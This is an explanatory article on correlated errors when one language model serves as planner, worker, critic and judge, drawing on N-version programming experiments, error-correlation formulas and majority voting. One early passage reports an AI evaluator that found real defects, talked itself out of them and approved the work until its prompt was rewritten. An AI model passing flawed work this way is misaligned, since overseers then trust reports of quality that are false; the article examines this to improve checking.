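# Correlated failures when one foundation model fills every role in a pipeline

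## When planner, worker, critic and judge are the same model

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people apply to many tasks through prompts or further training. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen are well-known families. Many AI systems call such a model several times in a sequence, or pipeline. One call plans the task, another does the work, another looks for faults in the result, and a last one decides whether the result is good enough. Each of these jobs is a role. A call's role depends mostly on its role prompt, which is the text at its start, along with the material it can see and the tools it can use.

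Very often one model fills all the roles. The critic may then have the same gap in knowledge that caused the worker's error, even though a diagram of the pipeline shows them as separate components. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several components fail on the same input for the same reason. A blind spot is a kind of error that a model both makes and fails to notice. In a single-model pipeline, a blind spot can become a common-mode failure of the work and every check on it.

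The names of the roles vary, but the jobs are fairly stable. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a leader or coordinator, a worker or executor, and a critic or evaluator, and treats the judge as a form of evaluator. It says critics bring "checks and balances" to the workflow. The prompts that create these roles can be very short. In the pipeline of *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), the planner is told to write a concise step-by-step plan without a final answer, and the critic is told to assess whether that plan is correct and complete. A refiner then rewrites the plan, and a solver answers the question after being warned that the plan may contain incorrect content. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses similar wording for its planner and critic. It gives all its agents the same system prompt, the standing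 instruction that comes before everything else, so only a few sentences of role prompt separate the planner from the critic. In the Qwen version, the system prompt introduces every agent as Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud.

### One task through the pipeline

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a pipeline that builds whole web applications. In the first version, its three agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5. One test began with a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor (for the games' small moving images) and a mode for playing the result.

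The planner expanded the sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten rounds. The generator, the worker here, wrote the code. Before each round, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The evaluator was both critic and judge. As critic, it operated the running program through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and filed bugs; one round had 27 criteria to test. As judge, it scored the round against fixed thresholds and sent the work back if any score fell below its threshold.

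A single agent given the same request produced a game maker that looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The full pipeline produced one whose games worked, at more than twenty times the cost. Giving one model several roles evidently helped, but a comparison of two runs cannot separate the effect of checking from the effects of planning and the larger budget.

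At first, the evaluator would find a real defect, reason that it did not matter, and approve the work. The engineer read its logs, found where its judgment was off, and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds, the grading became reasonable. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own output.

A different flaw remained in both the single agent's version and the pipeline's, even though a planner, a generator and an evaluator had all worked on the latter. Users had to create sprites and characters before they could fill a level, but the interface didn't indicate this. The engineer attributed the flaw to a gap in the "base model's product intuition", while allowing that more work on the pipeline might help. In a later build, a music studio, the evaluator caught a record button that switched on without capturing any sound. Its feedback was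 less useful on whether the music was any good, because Claude cannot hear.

Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, follows the same pattern with more roles. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Supervisor that plans, a Generation agent that writes hypotheses, a Reflection agent that reviews them and a Ranking agent that compares them in a tournament, all running on Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a shorter public account, most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses. When the researchers altered one component at a time, they found that giving the Reflection agent search tools kept out hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible, and that prompting the Ranking agent to stage a scientific debate made it less sensitive to the order of the candidates.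 Gottweis and colleagues still list imperfect factuality and hallucination among the limitations that the whole system inherits from its underlying models. Their strongest evidence that the hypotheses were good came from laboratory experiments.

### What the roles share and what can differ

Roles that run on the same model share its weights, so they share the errors and gaps it picked up from its training data, the habits it learned in later training, and its inability to process some kinds of input. They also share a provider, so they depend on the same servers and update schedule. The developer can still vary the prompt, the context (what each call gets to read), the tools, and the random sampling used to choose words. For example, a critic can start in a fresh context that includes the work but not the conversation that produced it.

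Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that agents are not independent voters because they share pretraining data, biases from alignment training, and anchors in their prompts. They call the result "confabulation consensus", in which several agents repeat the same unsupported reasoning and agree on a wrong answer. The anchors are the easiest of the three to overlook because they have nothing to do with the weights. In its work on web design, Anthropic gave the generator and evaluator the same four grading criteria. Phrases in the criteria, such as one about museum-quality design, pulled the pages toward a single look, and an evaluator with that phrase in its own prompt had little reason to mark that look down.

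Roles that share a model can even have some weights of their own. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to fill three roles: an actor that translates a problem into a formal planning language, a judge that scores the translation, and an editor. Each role has about 1.67% of the parameters to itself. The more important difference is how the judge learns. It gains a point for approving a translation that a conventional planning program can solve and loses a point for approving one that the program cannot. It gains half a point for a correct rejection and loses half a point for a mistaken one. The planning program is an external check whose result does not come from a language model, and during training it gives the judge information that the actor could not provide by assessing its own work.

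Whether a repair to one role is enough depends on where the error comes from.

| Cause of the error | Example | Where a repair takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | Anthropic's evaluator excused real defects | In that role, once its prompt changes |
| Missing tool | Co-Scientist's reviewer let implausible ideas through until it could search | In that role |
| Random sampling | One draft of several contains a slip | In that call, by running it again |
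| Text common to several prompts | A phrase in the criteria narrowed the designs | In every role that reads the text |
| Training data or missing ability | No agent can hear the music | In every role if the model changes; otherwise role by role, with outside help |
| Provider's update | A new version handles some inputs worse | In every role, by returning to the old version |
| Provider's outage | No call gets an answer | In every role, by switching to another provider |

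A developer can use prompting to make up for a gap in training data in one role. The engineer at Anthropic wanted the generator to build AI agents into its applications, a subject too recent for Claude's training data to cover well, and got it to do so after enough work on the prompt. But the developer has to know that the gap exists, and the roles that might have reported it have the same gap.

When one model fills every role, an update changes all of them at once. When Anthropic moved its pipeline to Claude Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed its work split into rounds, and the evaluator became an unnecessary expense for many tasks, though it still helped on the hardest parts. The developer chose that update, and it was an improvement. But a provider can also change the model behind an unchanged name, which can introduce a new weakness into the planner, worker, critic and judge on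 the same day. An outage also stops every role, but it is easier to notice than a new weakness.

### Random and systematic error

An error is random if it comes and goes between runs on the same input, and systematic if it returns every time. Language models make both kinds. A model that is wrong on 10% of tasks may have a 10% chance of failing each task, or it may fail the same 10% of tasks every time and get the rest right. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish these cases. Running the tasks again can expose the random errors, but even a majority vote over a thousand runs would leave the systematic ones in place.

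Real models fall in between, and voting amplifies the model's tendency on each question. If the model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three runs is wrong 10.4% of the time. If it gets the question wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. If they never do, correlation between the voters only slows the approach to the right answer.

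*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the errors of separate calls are statistically independent as long as each call uses a different random seed, the number that fixes its random choices. If so, five votes from agents that err 5% of the time reduce the error to 0.11%. But changing the seed varies only the random part of the error, not the systematic part. The design also spreads the votes over models from several developers, which is a better reason to hope for independence, and the paper also considers what happens when the assumption fails.

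### Counting votes that overlap

Suppose three voters each err on 10% of yes-or-no tasks and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, exactly two of them are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three with probability 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose the voters all share one answer half the time, as if two had copied the third, and vote independently the rest of the time. The shared answer is wrong 10% of the time, so the majority is wrong in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of cases. Voting now removes about a third of a single voter's errors, compared with almost three-quarters when the voters are fully independent.

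Extra voters do little about it:

| Voters | Wrong majority if independent | Wrong majority if the outcome is shared half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

The error in the right-hand column cannot fall below 5%, because the voters always share half of the original 10% error. If Patel and colleagues' five votes also shared half of their errors, the error after voting would be about 2.6%.

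To measure overlap in a real system, write down for each voter a 1 for every task it gets wrong and a 0 for every task it gets right. The correlation between two such lists is the phi coefficient:

φ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Phi is 0 when the errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when the two voters fail on exactly the same tasks. In the example above, two independent voters would both be wrong on about 10 tasks in 1,000. If they share an outcome half the time, they are both wrong on 55, and φ = (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. Phi measures the overlap but not its cause, because tasks that are hard for everyone raise it even between voters with nothing else in common.

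Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts phi into a number of votes with a formula from survey statistics that goes back to Leslie Kish in 1965. The derivation is short. Let k voters have the same error variance σ², and let every pair have the correlation φ. The share of wrong votes then has the variance (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). With n independent voters it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

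n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Three voters at φ = 0.5 count as 1.5 independent voters. As the number of voters k grows, the effective number n approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it, so at φ = 0.5 a group of any size counts as at most two independent voters. Aksu derives the same formula in the same way and gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

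Measured correlations can be much higher than that. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for e-commerce, used 21 judge configurations that varied in model and prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family (related models of one developer or lineage) and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, even an unlimited panel would be worth at most 1.9 votes with the same-family correlation and 2.9 with the cross-family one. The paper concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family. Kohli likewise found that the dependence between judges persisted when the prompt wording or the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, was changed. Both results concern judges, so a well-chosen prompt or tool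 may still make more difference to a critic.

The floor under a panel's error rate depends on the share of tasks on which most voters go wrong together, not on the cap on effective votes. Suppose voters are always right on half the tasks and wrong 20% of the time, independently, on the other half. Their average error is again 10%, and φ is 0.11, which caps the panel at nine effective votes. Yet a majority vote of three is wrong on 5.2% of tasks and a majority vote of nine on 1.0%, and the error rate keeps falling as voters are added, because the typical voter is more likely right than wrong on every task. The share of tasks on which most voters fail together can't be calculated from φ alone, which is one reason to look at which tasks a system fails on as well as how many.

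### A worker followed by a critic

Planner and worker form a chain, so an early error carries into later steps. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to find. But a plain chain is not harmed when its roles fail on the same tasks. If planner and worker each fail on 10% of tasks, and the result is right only when both succeed, independent failures leave 81% of results right, while failures on exactly the same tasks leave 90%. Overlapping failures do harm only where one role exists to catch or outvote another.

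Suppose a worker errs on 10% of tasks and the critic misses 20% of those errors, so 2% of tasks end in an uncaught error. If the critic is the same model as the worker and misses 60% of the errors it would have made itself, the rate rises to 6%, assuming it would have made all of the worker's errors. If half of the worker's errors are instead random slips, which the critic misses only 20% of the time, the rate is 4%.

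The 60% figure is an illustration, but φ shows how much overlap would produce it. Suppose a critic solves each yes-or-no task itself and objects when its answer differs from the worker's. If both have error rate p, the critic misses a fraction p + φ(1 − p) of the worker's errors. When p = 10%, it misses 10% of them at φ = 0, 55% at φ = 0.5, 60% at φ ≈ 0.56, and all of them at φ = 1. A critic that inspects the work instead of redoing it may miss fewer errors, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

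A critic that rejects everything misses no errors, so a measure of its usefulness must also count how often it accepts correct work. Aksu therefore divides the rate at which the critic accepts correct work by the rate at which it accepts wrong work. If the critic's errors are independent of the worker's, given whether the work is correct, acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is right by this ratio. The worker above starts at odds of 9 to 1. A critic that accepts all correct work and 20% of wrong work has a ratio of 5 and raises the odds to 45 to 1. If it accepts 60% of wrong work instead, the ratio is 1.67 and the odds rise only to 15 to 1. A critic that accepts right and wrong work equally often has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance doesn't change the odds.

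Adding a second critic reduces uncaught errors much further only if it brings new evidence. If two critics each miss 60% of errors independently, adding the second would cut uncaught errors from 6% to 3.6%. If the second critic is the same model reading the same material, it will tend to miss what the first one missed, and the figure will stay close to 6%. The evaluator at Anthropic partly avoided this limit by running the program, which showed whether a character moved when someone pressed a key, something that reading the code could not settle.

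Detecting an error does not fix it. Sending rejected work back to the worker helps only if the next attempt turns out differently, which is reasonable to expect after a random slip but not when the model makes the same error every time. Having a judge pick the best of several drafts likewise works only if at least one draft is right. When one model fills every role, the practical question is therefore whether any role can detect another's mistake, correct it, or replace the faulty work with something better.

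## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, protects a system against mistakes in its own software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, without talking to one another. All N versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority answer. A fault in one of three versions does no harm as long as the other two get that input right. Separate teams share far less than roles that run on one model, so their record shows how often programs still fail together when nobody has copied anything.

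Proponents of multi-version programming assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. If so, three versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would produce a wrong majority on about three inputs in a million. The method was already in use when Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two for signalling around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version would need less testing than a program that worked alone, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

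### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem still tend to make the same mistakes. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor by testing 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results, and one wrong result or a crash counted as a failure.

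The students worked in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. It then ran on a million more random inputs, alongside a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

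Programs written on opposite sides of the country also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. The faults they describe as unshared were mostly slips. For instance, one programmer typed the wrong array index, and the program failed 1,297 times. The shared faults they describe were errors of understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that made the second fail.

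But programs can share a mistake and still rarely fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer keeps only a few digits. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The rest of each program affected which inputs it got wrong.

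Knight and Leveson suggest that a large proportion of the faults may have been shared because compilers and ordinary tests catch the slips that one programmer makes but miss the misconceptions that many programmers have. If so, testing reduces the number of faults but makes those that remain more likely to be shared.

The programmers were students, which is an obvious objection to the study. The researchers reply that their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

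Voting still improved reliability on average in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that, across all possible trios of the 27 programs, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. They add that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why separate teams fail together

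*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail on the same inputs even if the teams that wrote them had no influence on each other. The explanation assumes only that some inputs are harder than others.

Hiring a team to write a program for a given specification amounts to drawing one at random from all the programs that programmers might write for it. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on x. The chance that a randomly drawn program fails on a random input is the average difficulty, p = E[θ], where E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs.

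Now hire two teams separately. On any particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x) whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of that square, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

If two programs each failed with probability p and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input with probability p². The probability that both fail exceeds p² by exactly the variance of difficulty across inputs. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

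Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Share of programs that fail (θ) | Chance that two programs both fail (θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% | 9% |
| Weighted average | | 0.58% | 0.37% |

If the two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.58% squared, or about 0.0034%. The actual chance is 110 times higher. The correlation between their failures, measured by the phi coefficient, whose numerator is this same variance, is about 0.64, even though neither team knows the other exists.

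Independently written programs fail together more often than statistical independence would predict, unless every input is equally difficult. High reliability does not remove this excess, because a very reliable program usually fails on only a few awkward inputs, which means that difficulty is very uneven.

To see how much uneven difficulty could matter, Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution they thought plausible. On 98.98% of inputs, no program fails, and on the hardest inputs, 10% of programs do. A single program fails on about one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a vote of five versions would reduce that rate by more than five orders of magnitude. With uneven difficulty, the vote reduces it by about two orders of magnitude, and getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions instead of five.

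The problem is worse if some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail. As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the frequency of such inputs, the same limit Aksu found for panels of AI voters. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises slightly with more.

### Using different methods on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams draw from the same collection of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, because what is hard with method A may be easy with method B. The formula becomes:

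P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

When two programs use different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. If programs that use method A fail mostly on inputs where programs that use method B succeed, and vice versa, an A program and a B program will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment rather contrived and doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, though they think it reasonable to expect different methods to overlap somewhat less than identical ones. In a pipeline of language models, using a different model is the natural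 counterpart of using a different method.

However, pairing the best method with a very different but much worse one can give a less reliable system than using the best method twice. The formula also applies only to systems that fail when both versions fail, as when a worker makes an error and a critic misses it. A majority vote of three is less straightforward, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that mixing methods can even make it worse.

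A majority vote among three programs can fail more often even when each pair of programs shares fewer failures. For example, three separate groups of inputs might each make up 5% of the total. Programs written by method A always fail on groups 1 and 2, those by method B on groups 2 and 3, and those by method C on groups 1 and 3. Every program fails on 10% of inputs, and three programs by the same method fail on the same 10%, so their vote fails there too. With one program from each method, any two share failures on only 5% of inputs, but each pair shares a different group. Two of the three programs are therefore wrong on each group, and the vote fails on 15% of inputs.

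### The same specification, given to coding agents

For decades the strongest practical argument against N-version programming was its price. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N versions cost around N times as much as one, but language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to try again. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They replaced the students with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs.

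One experiment combined five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 failed to deliver a program or crashed immediately.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The ratio in 1986 was ten. The lower ratio is poor evidence that agents are more varied than students, because one program failed 10,469 times and joint failures with it make up about three-quarters of the expected number. Among the Pascal programs, there were 419 joint failures, where independence predicts 2.7.

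There were also 419 among the Python programs and 419 among the Rust programs. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to one geometry problem. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the failures were concentrated in two of those conditions. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, a program with this mistake reports that the points do not fit.

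Acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal a mistake that affects very few inputs. For example, a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Changing the agent system or the language made only a modest difference to how often two failing programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%), 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%), and 81 of 146 pairs in different languages (55%).

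Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method.

The number 419 comes up again here, and it shows what the voting did. From the published counts, one can work out that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of these failed on nothing else. The program with 10,469 failures was one of the other two. Two further programs shared a separate set of ten failing inputs, and a last one failed entirely by itself. The averages then break down as follows:

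| Inputs | Mean failures, single program | Mean failures, trio |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 on which 18 programs fail | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| The 10 on which two programs fail | 0.4 | less than 0.1 |
| Those on which only one program fails | 229.9 | 0 |
| All | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting eliminated every failure unique to one program but barely reduced the failures that many programs shared. A program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18 that fail on the same 419 inputs. A trio has a 31% chance of containing at least two of them, in which case it fails on all 419. More than nine-tenths of the unshared failures came from one program, so discarding it would have lowered the mean for the remaining 47 to about 173 failures without any voting.

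A vote of all 48 programs would have done better. Only 18 failed on the 419 inputs, so the correct answer would have won 30 to 18 every time. If seven more programs had made the circumcircle mistake, the same vote would have been wrong on all 419. The switch from right to wrong is the threshold in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and nobody can tell from the votes alone which side of it they are on.

Choosing a good programmer worked just as well. All 11 of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests gave the right output for all one million inputs. Any three of them would come from one agent system and one developer's models, yet no mixed trio could do better, and almost a third of all possible trios did worse. The researchers could find this out only because they had a reference program to compare with.

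### How much of the possible gain is left

One specification with one dominant mistake gives little basis for conclusions about models in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. They discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

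One measure of the value of voting is the gain that a group of programs makes over its average member, divided by the gain it would make if failures were independent. For all groups together, this ratio was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. The share of problems solved completely rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five.

The source of the programs made a clear difference:

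| Programs in the group | Share of the gain, three programs | Share of the gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

When three programs were combined, each of the twelve models achieved more of the possible gain if the other programs came from different models than if they were more of its own attempts. Changing the prompt made very little difference, even though one of the three prompt styles told the model to find an unconventional solution. This fits the earlier evidence that giving the same model a new role prompt does not add an independent vote.

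Still, even the mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. Part of the shortfall is probably the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. The calculation for independence treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so any variation in difficulty shows up as correlation. Nogueira and colleagues tried to limit this effect by measuring coincident failures on edge cases separately. Failures overlapped more on the edge cases, and the gap between same-model and different-model pairs was wider there. So the choice of model seems to matter most on edge cases, where a check would be most useful.

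The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in it were arranged. On another problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs because they worked through a long series of steps instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

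None of the mixed groups beat the best model alone. GPT-OSS, the strongest of the twelve, solved 98% of problems completely, counting only solutions that had passed the basic tests. Groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, the best pairing, reached 97%. The least correlated pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But a group that realises a large share of its possible gain can be worse than its best member if the others are weak enough. The study left out the largest models of its time, so the exact figures may not apply to today's systems.

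### When the specification is the shared part

Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because they have precise statements and one right answer. Their results show that programs fail together even when the instructions are clear. Unclear instructions are another cause of shared failures, and changing the model cannot remove it because every model receives the same text.

Knight and Leveson rewrote the missile specification before giving it to their students, because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity or any other defect in the rewritten text. Ron and colleagues, who worked from the same document forty years later, trace most of the failures to weaknesses in it.

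For the circumcircle mistake, Knight and Leveson's view seems closer to the truth. The specification says clearly enough that the points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. Programs that use the circumcircle get the geometry wrong. A more explicit specification could have warned against this, but programmers who knew more about triangles could have avoided the mistake without a warning.

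The angle conditions in the specification are defective. A condition holds if an angle is smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is an input. Three points form two angles, one measured clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and the glossary allows programs to use either. Both give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires programs to compare numbers to only six significant digits, so the choice of angle can change the result.

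Suppose the limit, π − ε, is 0.5 and the angle is 0.499995. To six significant digits, the angle is smaller than the limit, so the condition holds. Measured the other way, the angle is 5.7831903 and the limit is 5.7831853. Both round to 5.78319, so the condition does not hold. A programmer can follow the document faithfully and get either answer. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle one way, the reference program measured it the other way, and the experiment recorded the difference as failures by Gemini.

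When a specification is ambiguous, a vote returns the most popular reading, which may not be what the customer wanted. Including models from other developers adds votes but doesn't establish which reading is correct. The same applies to a pipeline in which a worker and a critic both use a planner's instructions as their specification. If the plan leaves out a requirement, even a critic from a different model family can approve work that lacks it, because the work matches the plan.

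A second source of information about what the customer meant can help. The students in 1986 could send questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. The agents in 2026 had a fixed set of documents. Another option is to write the specification twice. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which two independent specifications in a formal language were checked mathematically for consistency before any programming began. They also describe an experiment in which one person wrote three specifications, each in a different language. They considered these specifications independent in syntax only.

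Disagreement between versions can be a useful warning if someone checks it before the vote hides it. Ron and colleagues suggest using clusters of failures to find ambiguous passages in the specification automatically. This works only when versions read a passage differently, because if they all misread it in the same way, they won't disagree.

Keeping the teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used separately written software on several airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing rejected it because separate development would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers, and this communication was an important defence against errors in the requirements.

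## Asking one model many times and taking the majority answer

In a method researchers call self-consistency, a developer asks one model the same question several times, sets aside the reasoning in each response, and takes the most common final answer. The model generates each response from the question alone, so no response can influence another, but they all come from the same model.

A model has some probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and repeated sampling estimates those probabilities. With enough samples, a developer can identify the model's most likely answer with high confidence, but the only reason to believe that answer is still that the model is most likely to give it.

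Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The other 15% of its answers are also wrong, but no two of them are the same. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote turns out as follows:

| Samples | Right answer wins | Common wrong answer wins | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 10 | 43% | 57% | 99.4% |
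| 100 | 29% | 71% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% | almost 100% |

Taking the majority answer from ten samples helps slightly, because scattered answers no longer win. If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more than ten samples mostly makes the vote more certain to return that answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the majority answer is right falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

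The number of samples needed to identify the model's most frequent answer depends on its lead over the second most frequent. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives an upper limit of about 4/(p₁ − p₂)² samples for 95% confidence, where p₁ and p₂ are the two answers' probabilities. A lead of 50 percentage points takes about 16 samples, and the five-point lead in the example takes about 1,600. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a guarantee that depends on the lead in the same way, and both results hold even when the most frequent answer is wrong.

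### What a vote converges to

On a yes-or-no question, the right answer wins in the long run only if the model gives it more than half the time, which is the threshold in Aksu's theorem. On a question with many possible answers, the right one only has to be more frequent than any other. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer the model gives only 20% of the time can still win if the wrong answers all differ.

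As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote over a set of questions approaches the share of questions whose most frequent answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this and measures the limit on published samples, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, attempted each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% with about 64 samples and then barely moved. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer was in the minority but the wrong answers were split among several alternatives.

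Bay and Yearick also checked whether the samples for a given problem depended on one another. The model's success rate on each problem barely changed across five separate sessions, and the remaining correlation between samples, after accounting for the problem's difficulty, was about 0.0007. Across the whole benchmark, however, two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40 because some problems were much harder for the model than others. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in separately written programs.

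Because voting removes random errors but not systematic ones, it can change which of two models is more accurate. A model that is always right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and always wrong on the rest stays at 70%, while one that is right 65% of the time on every question approaches 100% with enough votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports that one real model overtook another after voting, despite lower accuracy on single calls.

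### Producing the right answer and finding it

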